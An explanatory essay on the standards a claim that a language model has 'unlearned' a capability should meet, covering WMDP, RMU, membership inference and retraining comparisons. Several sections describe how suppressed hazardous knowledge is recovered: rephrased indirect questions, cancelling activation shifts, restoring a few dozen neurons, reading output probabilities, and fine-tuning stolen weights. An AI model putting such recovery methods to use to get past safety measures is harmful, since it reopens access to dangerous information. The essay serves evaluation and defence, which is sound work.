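# What standard should a claim that an AI model has lost a capability meet?

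## What does it mean to say a model has lost a capability?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developer trained it on. Some of what it learns is unwelcome, because text gathered from the web can include a private person's medical history, a novel still in copyright, or laboratory papers that would help someone make a pathogen. Developers therefore sometimes make a removal claim, which is a statement that a model lacks a named capability or piece of knowledge, or is not influenced by certain data. Regulators, copyright holders and governments worried about biological weapons have reasons to want such claims and to ask how reliable they are.

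Suppose a developer releases a model with the statement "This model cannot help with dangerous virology." The plainest reading is that the model does not give out the target information when asked, a standard called non-disclosure. Someone who asks for a protocol that would make a virus spread more easily, for example, gets a refusal or gibberish.

A second reader takes the sentence to mean that the model behaves as if it had never read the virology papers. The comparison is with a never-trained model, a reference model that the developer trains in the same way but without the material in question. The model meets the standard of indistinguishability if no test can show a difference between the two models larger than a stated tolerance.

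Someone deciding whether to let the public download the model may take the claim of a lost capability to mean that nobody will be able to teach it back easily. A model meets this standard, called relearning resistance, if restoring the capability by further training takes at least a stated amount of data or compute (computing work).

The claim that a model has lost a capability can be true on one reading and false on another. A model that reliably refuses to answer virology questions meets non-disclosure even if it has learned the contents of every published virology paper. If a model was never trained on virology, it meets indistinguishability, but someone with a folder of papers might train it on them at little cost.

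### Weights, and who holds them

If a model has a capability, it is stored in the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The weights are the numbers that represent those strengths. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model practises predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that work.

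So it matters who has the weights (the model's parameters). A hosted model stays on the developer's machines, and users reach it only through a service that can filter and monitor what they do. Anyone can download, run and further train an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it without being monitored. A filter released with an open-weight model is a separate program that users can leave off. "This model cannot help with dangerous virology" is therefore a much stronger claim about an open-weight model than about a hosted one, though the gap is smaller for hosted services that let customers fine-tune.

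### Filtering the data, or changing the model

Data filtering removes material from the training data before the developer trains the model. A rule or a classifier flags documents on, say, making pathogens more transmissible, and the developer drops them. The finished model has then never been trained on the documents that the filter caught. But finding all the relevant documents is hard. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Filtering also can't change a model that has already been trained. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that an adversary may restore the filtered information by fine-tuning the model.

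Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text of the forget set less probable. Most versions add a second term to preserve the model's behaviour on retained text. Li and colleagues developed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which instead works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. On hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random direction and increases their magnitude, so that later layers can make little use of them. On harmless text, it penalises any change from the original model. RMU minimises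 the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how much weight the developer gives to avoiding unintended damage. Li and colleagues changed only three layers of the network, and they concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it.

### Removing an influence and suppressing an output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who call for unlearning want two different things, removal and suppression, and tend to treat them as one. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights, while suppression keeps particular content out of the outputs.

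A developer can't delete a document from a trained model the way a database owner can delete one row and leave the others alone, because no one can identify which weights hold the document. The dependable way to remove it is to train a new model without it. The literature calls this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for large models. Some exact methods are less expensive. One of them, SISA, splits the data among many separate models so that a deletion request requires retraining only one, but the developer has to build the system that way from the start. Suppression costs less. The developer either trains the model further to steer it away from the content or adds a filter and leaves the weights unchanged.

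Suppressing information does not remove it, because it may still be in the weights and come out in a way the developer did not anticipate. If a law requires a person's record to be removed from the training data, filtering the outputs is probably not enough. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole still holds the information that somebody wanted removed. The same would be true of a filter for dangerous virology.

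Removal does not achieve suppression either, because models generalise and can produce things that were not in their training data. A model trained without any document containing a certain phone number may still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also give a real example, the image generator CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences and used no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something that resembles him when asked, because the licensed pictures included personal photographs in which he appears. Similarly, a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would accept a general-purpose model trained without high-school chemistry.

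Both operations also cause unintended damage, and neither controls how a person uses an answer. An answer about an innocuous reaction may supply the one step a user was missing.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or suppress it. It suggests that privacy law may require removal, while safety may need only suppression. Suppression does seem roughly enough for safety in a hosted model. This is doubtful for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and suppression by fine-tuning is an obvious thing to train away. In any case, the designers' intention is a poor guide to what a method does. The survey reviews evidence that gradient ascent, the standard removal method, often behaves like suppression.

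These meanings of loss can't be ranked on a single scale from weakest to strongest. As the phone number example shows, a model from which the developer has perfectly removed a set of documents can still output what was in them, so it can meet indistinguishability and fail non-disclosure. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) does use a single ranking, with behavioural suppression at the bottom and "true forgetting" at the top, and it equates true forgetting with a defence that holds even against an attacker who has the weights. But true forgetting doesn't stop an attacker who has both the weights and the missing papers from teaching the model what it lacks.

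### These documents, or this kind of help

Another problem with "dangerous virology" is that it does not name any documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, separate targets that a dataset defines from targets that a policy defines. For a dataset-defined target, such as "these 400 papers", success always means that the model matches one trained on everything else. A policy-defined target is a kind of help that the model should not give, and somebody has to decide what it includes because the training data cannot settle that. For example, if a developer promises that a model has forgotten bomb-making, does that cover only step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them? If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital?

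Targets defined by a dataset are easier to specify, though not as easy as they look. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song usually doesn't know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates taught it the words. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study how to turn such a request into a forget set, the data to be unlearned. Even when they chose the forget set with the evaluation in mind, they suppressed the requested text almost completely but also harmed content that nobody had asked to remove.

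A capability usually belongs with the policy-defined targets because it can't be traced to a specific set of training examples. Skill at troubleshooting a virology experiment draws on virology papers, but also on general biology, statistics and much else that nobody would call dangerous. One approach is to treat a handful of documents as a sample of the unwanted behaviour and aim for a model that was never trained on any example of it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim this way but notes that it has a limit, because a general capability, such as detecting edges in an image, may arise from so many different examples that no natural subset of the data corresponds to it. How close dangerous virology is to that limit is an open question, since some of it consists of rare, specialised protocols that a filter could plausibly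 find and some is ordinary skill used for harm.

The two kinds of target, datasets and capabilities, sometimes overlap. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from a rival's system and later has to undo the training. The target is a dataset, but its main effect may be a derived capability, meaning a general skill that came partly from the forget set (the data to be removed) and goes beyond reproducing it. If the model refuses to repeat the stolen solutions but still solves new problems with the skill it gained from them, the solutions still influence it.

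Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion defined by a dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues, who also objected to loose usage that year, call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour. A developer who announces that it has "unlearned" dangerous virology has told the public what sort of operation it ran, but nothing about the result.

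### WMDP, the usual test

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four answer choices, so blind guessing gets about 917 questions right, or 25%.

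WMDP uses proxy questions because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the dangerous kind, and experts removed whatever looked too sensitive. The biology questions cover topics such as reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence), the history of bioweapons programmes, and viral vectors, which medicine uses to deliver gene therapy. Li and colleagues included vectors because they judged that wide public access to the details would bring little benefit and might do harm. That judgement is a reasonable policy decision, which fits Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability rather than the deletion of any dataset.

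According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score on the multiple-choice questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. The claim about low scores is the weaker of the two, because a model can also score low when it has the knowledge but fails to express it in this format. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions leave out the open-ended case, in which a user supplies some of the missing information and asks the model to reason about it.

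Li and colleagues used RMU to lower the scores of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. Its average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its accuracy on MMLU's own virology and computer-security questions fell sharply. RMU did not reliably separate introductory virology from dangerous virology, a distinction that human experts also find hard to make.

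### Compared with what?

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score on the benchmark's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a model that had never read hazardous virology might work out some answers from general biology and score 35% or 40%. Li and colleagues had no such model to compare with. Their biology forget set was a collection of published papers behind the benchmark's questions. The papers stood in for a topic, so Li and colleagues didn't need to establish whether Zephyr-7B had trained on them.

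The missing model is a counterfactual, the model that would exist if the developer had acted differently. Indistinguishability depends entirely on this counterfactual, and a developer has some freedom in choosing it. Suppose the forget set is three virology papers and the retain set contains three hundred more on the same subject. A model trained without the three would be almost the same as the original, so the developer could do nothing and truthfully report a match. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that, in general, leaving a model alone already comes close to meeting the dataset-defined goal if the model has not memorised the listed examples. The same claim would be much harder to support if the comparison were with a model trained on none of the 303 papers.

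It is sometimes hard to say what the counterfactual model would do. Liu asks how a language model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. The counterfactual model might give a vague answer or a confident wrong one, and an unlearned model's answer could be similar to one of these and very different from the other.

Testing for non-disclosure means comparing a model's outputs with a rule, so it doesn't require a hypothetical model for comparison. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), the rule is that for any query, the probability of a revealing response must stay below a small tolerance. This is hard to verify because testers can try only some queries. The worst answer they find is a lower bound on how bad the model's answers can be, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes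 of safety testing in general.

Relearning resistance is measured by how much training it takes to restore a capability, but that amount can mislead on its own. Suppose a hundred documents are enough to restore a model's knowledge of virology, which makes the unlearning sound weak. If a model never trained on virology would need ninety documents, the unlearned model gives an attacker no head start, but if it would need ten thousand, the unlearned model had kept nearly all of the knowledge. The relearning ratio, which divides the number of documents the unlearned model needs by the number the never-trained model needs, is about 1.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

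## What does it show when a model stops giving the answer?

Non-disclosure is the easiest of the three standards to test, because a tester needs only the model, some prompts and a rule for marking the replies. To state it formally, the tester chooses a distribution D of prompts, a set R of replies that would reveal the target, and a tolerance ε. If x is a prompt drawn from D and y is the model's reply to x, the model meets the standard when

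Pr(y ∈ R) ≤ ε.

A model that printed only blank lines would pass a test of whether it had stopped giving the answer, so *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* adds the condition that capabilities unrelated to the target should stay about the same. The paper's bound applies to every query, but no tester can check them all, so the number reported to support a removal claim is usually an average over a chosen set of prompts.

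The average can be low even when the target is easy to get. If ε is 0.1%, and one prompt in 2,000 is a roundabout question that always draws out the target while the rest never do, the average is 0.05% and the model passes. But anyone who has found that question can get the target every time. Even if every reply has only a 0.1% chance of giving the target away, a user who sends a thousand independent prompts has about a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

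### Which questions, and how to mark them

For hazardous knowledge, D is usually the list of WMDP questions, but many of these questions don't appear to test what is in the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set for distinctive words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that removed everything the cybersecurity texts had taught, and nothing else, should therefore leave the cybersecurity score well above the guessing rate of 25%.

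So a fall to 25% suggests that the method affected more than the forget set. That may be what the developer wanted. Li and colleagues, for example, tried to unlearn a whole subject from samples of it. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. But a method that merely disrupted how the model processes anything resembling the subject would produce the same pattern.

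On WMDP, the tester takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. The model never has to write the answer out, and a wrong letter doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks the knowledge. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about the level of random guessing. Turning down a single internal feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

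A model can also stop giving the right answer without refusing. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The method lowers Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU falls by less than one point. Since the weights are the same before and after, a score near chance isn't by itself evidence that anything has been removed from them.

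A tester can instead let the model answer in its own words, or measure the probability it gives the words of the true answer. These methods give different results. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 measures on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented writers, which a model is unlikely to have learned elsewhere. The study used 30 small models trained on the facts to be forgotten and 30 trained without them. It tested how often each measure correctly identified which of two models, drawn at random from each group, had been trained on the facts. Word overlap between the model's free-text answer and the true one was right for 72% of pairs, and the probability of the true answer for 82%. The truth ratio, which compares the probability of the true answer with that of false ones, was right for 95%.

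The truth ratio did much worse on models that had been through unlearning. For each measure, Lee and colleagues took the unlearned models that had scored as clean and trained them again on the forgotten facts. If those models were clean, their scores should then change about as much as the score of a model that had never been trained on those facts. On a scale where 1 means equal change, the truth ratio scored 0.23 and word overlap 0.20, most likely because the models still held something that their outputs had not shown. A measure that Lee and colleagues built on internal activations scored 0.90.

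### How RMU brings a score down

The unlearning method RMU brought Zephyr-7B's biology score close to guessing by training the model to produce a meaningless vector on hazardous text. The target for the activations at one layer is c·u, a fixed random direction u multiplied by a large number c. On hazardous text the penalty is ‖a − c·u‖², where a is the model's activation at that layer. This penalty is smallest when the model produces the same target vector whatever the text is about. On harmless text the penalty is ‖a − a₀‖², where a₀ is the original model's activation, so it is smallest when the activation stays the same as the original.

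Suppose someone then gives the model a WMDP question on reverse genetics. The early layers process the wording much as before. Because the prompt resembles the hazardous training text, the large vector overwhelms the early layers' output at the chosen layer. The later layers still run, but their input now contains little about the question, so the model's choice among A, B, C and D has little to do with which answer is right. Accuracy falls towards 25%. In free text, the model produces fragments of words and empty lines.

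RMU trains the model to respond incoherently when reverse genetics comes up. It doesn't train the model to believe something false about the subject or to be ignorant of it, and neither of its penalties involves an answer.

Cancelling the vector restores much of the lost score, as expected if derailing accounts for most of the effect. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B writes coherent text on hazardous topics again, and it recovers about 71% of the score it had lost in biology and about 45% of what it had lost in cybersecurity. The remaining loss has no settled explanation. Some of the knowledge may really be gone, or RMU may have damaged parts of the network that the model needs to use that knowledge.

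In an early version of their paper, however, Li and colleagues concluded that a close relative of RMU had done more than mask the information. They had trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer off the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. But this family of methods works by scrambling the activations, so a probe could fail even if the weights still held the facts.

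### Twenty-three models that had unlearned hacking

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that other groups had put through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They compared individual neurons in each checkpoint with the same neurons in the model before unlearning. When active, a neuron of the kind they studied adds a fixed vector to the model's running activations, so a researcher can see both what activates it and what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

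The detailed figures come from the Chinese technology press, in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers tested 23 checkpoints on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two formats. When the checkpoints had to answer with a letter, some scored close to 25%. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability that the model gave to the full text of each answer. In this format, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

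Some of those correct rankings may not come from the forgotten texts. Guessing would put the right answer first a quarter of the time, and a model never trained on those texts would do somewhat better by ruling out implausible options. But the model put the right answer first most of the time, which is well above a quarter.

The other nine checkpoints may not have lost the knowledge either. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the model's activations in one common direction whenever it processed a cybersecurity question. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the share of questions on which the right answer came first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. These checkpoints had looked like successes in both formats, and if the percentages refer to the same set of questions, they were among the nine, because the right answer had not originally come first on most of them.

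新智元 describes two mechanisms. In the first, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation, much as RMU's vector does. Shone and Dunlap compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The methods that look most successful in the letter format work this way, so a developer who chooses a method by its WMDP score will tend to choose one that disrupts the model.

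The second mechanism blocks the answer close to the output. It appeared with four methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO (which treat the forget set as examples of answers to avoid), and TAR, which was designed to withstand further training. In these models, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then be overridden near the end. Training had made a set of neurons that are active on all text fire at 3 to 50 times their usual strength, and at hundreds of times in TAR.

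Some of the changes were shallow. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several checkpoints, returning a few dozen of them to their earlier state was enough to put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

Losing a fact seems to look different. In a companion study, which 新智元 also reports, researchers disabled the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Borges, another Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues, rather than falling silent or producing gibberish. For 15 of the 18 facts in that study, removal took between 44 and 273 neurons. If the Borges answer is typical, a fluent wrong answer is better evidence of loss than broken text, though a model can also learn to give fluent wrong answers about things it knows.

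### French that a model can read but not write

A model that has stopped producing something altogether may still be able to use it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports an experiment on Google's model Gemma 3. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable thing. Suppressing a single feature specific to French stopped the model from producing French. The model still understood French, and its general reasoning, as measured by the MMLU benchmark, was intact.

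This model appears to have lost French on a test that counts French sentences in its output, but it can still explain what a French document means when asked in English. The experiment changes activations, not weights, so it doesn't prove that unlearning by fine-tuning works the same way, though the paper raises the possibility.

A model that never writes out a dangerous virology protocol may still understand one well enough to help a user carry it out, so a reply can be revealing without containing a protocol. For example, a user might paste in a procedure that keeps failing and ask which step is wrong, and the model might reply "the fourth". A marking rule that checks only for protocols would not count that reply as revealing, although it may be the help the user lacked. The set R has to include such answers, which are much harder to list than protocols are.

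### The case for stopping there

Whether a model still contains the information matters little if the harm comes from its replies. Li and colleagues make this argument for hosted models. They judge a model by its answers because a malicious user of such a service receives its outputs and has no access to its activations. The same holds for a patient whose diagnosis is somewhere in the weights. The risk to her from other users is that they will learn it from the model's outputs, so a diagnosis that never comes out in any form does her no harm of that kind.

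There is some evidence that suppression can withstand determined prompting. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would make a 34-billion-parameter model produce an answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but a version unlearned with a method related to RMU was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. They tried this on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so the result is encouraging but limited.

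The standard is also easy to apply because it doesn't require a comparison model that was never trained on the material. Once somebody has written the questions, a developer can run them automatically on every new version. The standard suits targets that a policy defines, because the tester doesn't have to trace a capability to particular documents. It also covers information that a model could infer without having been trained on it, such as a phone number.

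A developer whose goal is non-disclosure can also use any method that works, including filters or a separate program that checks replies. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This arrangement makes sense only if the aim is to control who gets which answers.

The test that caught 14 of the 23 checkpoints used output probabilities, which some services give their users. Users of those services may already be able to recover knowledge that the letter format misses. The developer can fix this by withholding the probabilities or including them in the test. Non-disclosure then seems a reasonable standard for a hosted model if the developer's prompts resemble those that hostile users will send, the developer repeats the test whenever the model changes, and the weights stay private.

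### Rephrasing, updates and theft

The prompts are the weakest of these conditions. In an example from *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, the fact to forget is that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, is a civil engineer. A model treated with RMU produces nonsense when a question about her father names her, but answers that he is a civil engineer when the question describes her as a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. Across indirect questions like this, RMU reduced leakage by only 6.7% compared with the original model, and a guardrail that screens incoming prompts reduced it by 11.2%.

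This is unsurprising given how RMU works. Its disruption starts when a prompt resembles the forget set, and a roundabout question may not resemble it enough. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise reports that changed questions gave different results from standard tests.

Checking the reply works better than checking the question. The same paper proposes a system called CURE, in which the model drafts an answer and a small add-on compares the draft with a list of forbidden facts and rewrites it if they overlap. This reduced leakage on indirect questions by 69.2%, but nearly a third of the original leakage remains, which few people would accept for pathogen protocols. CURE also has to store the facts that the model was supposed to forget.

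A developer may also undo the suppression by accident when updating the model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough for a researcher to read the knowledge directly from the weights. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of inputs, each standing for a concept. The researchers tuned the unlearning so that a network stopped recognising one concept but kept the others, then trained it further using only examples of the concepts it had kept.

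After gradient ascent, in 46% of the runs, the network came to recognise the forgotten concept again at least 80% of the time. The same happened in 83% of the runs after a second method, which subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the concept would have made. Both methods had barely changed the weights that encode the concept. In a third method, a student network learns to imitate the original on everything except the concept. With this method, the encoding was entirely different and the concept never returned.

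These networks are tiny, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a language model. Still, the experiment shows that a model can pass a test of non-disclosure perfectly and then fail it after an update unrelated to the target. The test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Developers often change hosted models, and some let customers fine-tune them, so a claim based on an earlier test may describe a version no longer in use.

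The argument from hosting no longer applies if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters, the monitoring or the limits on what the service returns. If the developer relied on a system like CURE, or on redirecting activations while the model runs, the stolen weights are those of the original model and still contain the capability. If the developer changed the weights by unlearning, the thief gets a modified model, but judging by the 23 checkpoints, the modification may be slight. The remaining protection then depends mostly on how much further training it takes to restore the capability. A removal claim that rests on non-disclosure therefore also depends on the developer's security against theft, and an outsider judging the claim has to judge that security as well.

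## What would it take to match a model that never saw the data?

Privacy law may give a patient the right to have her record's influence removed from a model, even if a filter stops the model from revealing the record. A company whose documents were used for training without permission may object to whatever the developer gained from them, even if the model never repeats a line. Requests like these call for a model that can't be distinguished from one that never saw the data.

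### Comparing distributions of models

Training involves chance. The developer starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same documents produce two different models. The formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. Let T be the training data and F the forget set. P_u is the distribution of models that a developer would get by training on T and then unlearning F, and P_r is the distribution from training on T without F from the start. Exact unlearning, as Yoon and colleagues state it, requires

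P_u = P_r

for every T and F. This is a property of the procedure, so nobody can establish it by looking at one finished model.

Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition automatically. Cheaper methods rarely do on large networks, so most research aims at approximate unlearning, which adds a measure of distance and a tolerance τ:

distance(P_u, P_r) ≤ τ.

A developer can measure the distance between the two models by comparing their weights, or only their outputs on a chosen set of prompts. A claim based on outputs covers only the prompts in that set. "Approximately unlearned" therefore means little unless the developer states how they measure the distance and how much difference they allow.

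A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one record. It uses two numbers, ε and δ (this ε is unrelated to the leakage tolerance in the test of non-disclosure). For every set S of possible models,

P_u(S) ≤ e^ε · P_r(S) + δ, and

P_r(S) ≤ e^ε · P_u(S) + δ.

If both numbers are zero, this is exact unlearning again.

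The inequalities are easier to read as a limit on any test. Suppose a tester receives a model and has to say whether it once contained the forget set. Whatever the test is, there is some set of models that it flags, and that set can serve as S. P_u(S) is then the true-positive rate, the share of unlearned models that the test correctly flags. P_r(S) is the false-positive rate, the share of never-trained models that it wrongly flags. So

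true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of models that never saw the data, and δ is 0. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so the test can catch at most 2.7% of unlearned models. A flag would then be weak evidence, because with equal numbers of both kinds of model, at least 27% of those flagged would never have seen the data. The limit on the share of unlearned models caught rises to 20% at ε = 3 and passes 100% at about ε = 4.6. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit, and the second inequality caps the share only at 99.97%. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a formal guarantee with ε = 8 for a model that a good test would identify almost every time.

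A few methods come with a proof of their ε and δ. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) describes one approach, which is to continue training the model on the retain set with random noise added. The noise makes a model that once learned from F harder to distinguish from one that never did. The developer needs the retain set, and must add more noise to get a smaller ε.

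### Membership inference

Most unlearning methods have no such proof, so researchers attack the models instead. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a paper on an unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses the same inequalities in reverse to estimate ε from a test's error rates.

The usual attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they weren't. To learn what probability is suspiciously high, the tester trains "shadow" models that imitate the developer's. Some are trained on the record and then made to unlearn it, while others are never trained on it. The tester then checks which group the developer's model resembles.

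Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, point out that researchers often confuse two questions. One is whether an outsider who can only query the unlearned model can tell a forgotten record from one that was never in the data. The other is whether the model's output on the forgotten record matches that of a model retrained without it. Suppose unlearning pushes the probability of the patient's diagnosis far below what the retrained model would give it. An attacker who looks only for suspiciously high probabilities finds nothing, but the two models' outputs don't match, and a cleverer attacker could take the unusually low probability as a sign that somebody asked for a deletion.

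They also object to averages, because models memorise some records much more strongly than others and a test on randomly chosen records mostly measures the easy cases. Naderloui and colleagues targeted vulnerable records. After unlearning by a form of gradient ascent, their attack identified at least 20% of the targeted records in two collections of small images, and up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences from a text dataset, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a tester achieved those rates on the comparison in the definition, with δ at 0 and sampling error ignored, ε would have to be at least about 3 for the images and 4 for the text.

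Such attacks take a lot of compute because the tester needs many models. According to Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, the guidelines for the NeurIPS competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of the model. That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

### Which never-trained model?

A developer who can train only one or two reference models needs to know how much such models vary. Some of the variation comes from the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and how the training data is shuffled. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and then unlearned a class of images from each. One method, SSD, always gives the same result from the same starting model, but the accuracy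 of the resulting models on the forgotten images varied across starting models with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. A developer who tested SSD on only one starting model could therefore have reported an accuracy far from the average.

Retrained models typically varied less than that. Randomness in training therefore makes the target slightly imprecise, but it doesn't explain a large gap between an unlearned model and the retrained ones.

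The fuzziness even suggests a way to set the tolerance. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a distance called FADE, which draws 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the reference. It then measures how much more probable each answer is under the model that wrote it than under the other:

FADE = E_r[log(p_r / p_u)] + E_u[log(p_u / p_r)].

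Here p_r and p_u are the probabilities that the reference and the unlearned model give to an answer, E_r averages over the reference's answers, and E_u averages over the unlearned model's. Identical models score zero. Cho and colleagues also measure the distance that randomness in training alone produces between models that never saw the data. If an unlearned model is within that distance of the reference, a stricter standard seems hard to justify.

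The order of training is a harder problem. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets. They changed only the position of the safety dataset, which teaches refusals, and then unlearned it in the same way each time. The other three datasets always came in the same order, so all four versions have the same target, a model trained on only those three datasets in that order.

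Models trained on the same data in different orders still differed after unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The change in accuracy on a school mathematics test also differed by more than 20% between orderings. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the average squared gap between two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of unlearning steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set, the step size and the initial difference between the models. With ρ = 0.05, a hundred extra steps multiply that lower bound by about 17,000.

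The result covers methods that use only the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent. These methods have no information about the order of training, so they can't correct for it. The result doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, certified methods, or systems whose developers prepared for deletion during training.

The reference model also depends on what replaces the omitted data. The gap left by one patient's record can be ignored, but a developer who leaves out a whole subject has to decide whether to shorten the reference run, repeat other documents or add new ones. The reference model will probably answer more virology questions correctly if the new documents cover general biology than if they are cookbooks. A developer who decides after testing can pick whichever reference is closest to the model being tested, so a removal claim should rest on a reference chosen before testing.

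### Copies, and text that other models wrote

A model that was not trained on the forgotten data may still be able to produce a fact from that data. The patient's diagnosis could appear in a newspaper article as well as in her medical record, and a request to remove only the record leaves the article in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should then be able to give the diagnosis, because a model retrained on the retain set can answer from the article.

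A model that never saw the removed data can still learn its contents from text written by other models. Suppose a developer trains a model on virology papers and has it write a million practice questions for its successor. The developer then removes the papers from the successor's training data but keeps the questions. By the definition, the questions are part of T and not of F, so the reference model trains on them too. The successor can therefore match the reference exactly and still have learned the contents of the papers from the questions. To prevent this, the developer would have to add the questions to the forget set or generate new ones with a model that never saw the papers, which would mean building another such model first.

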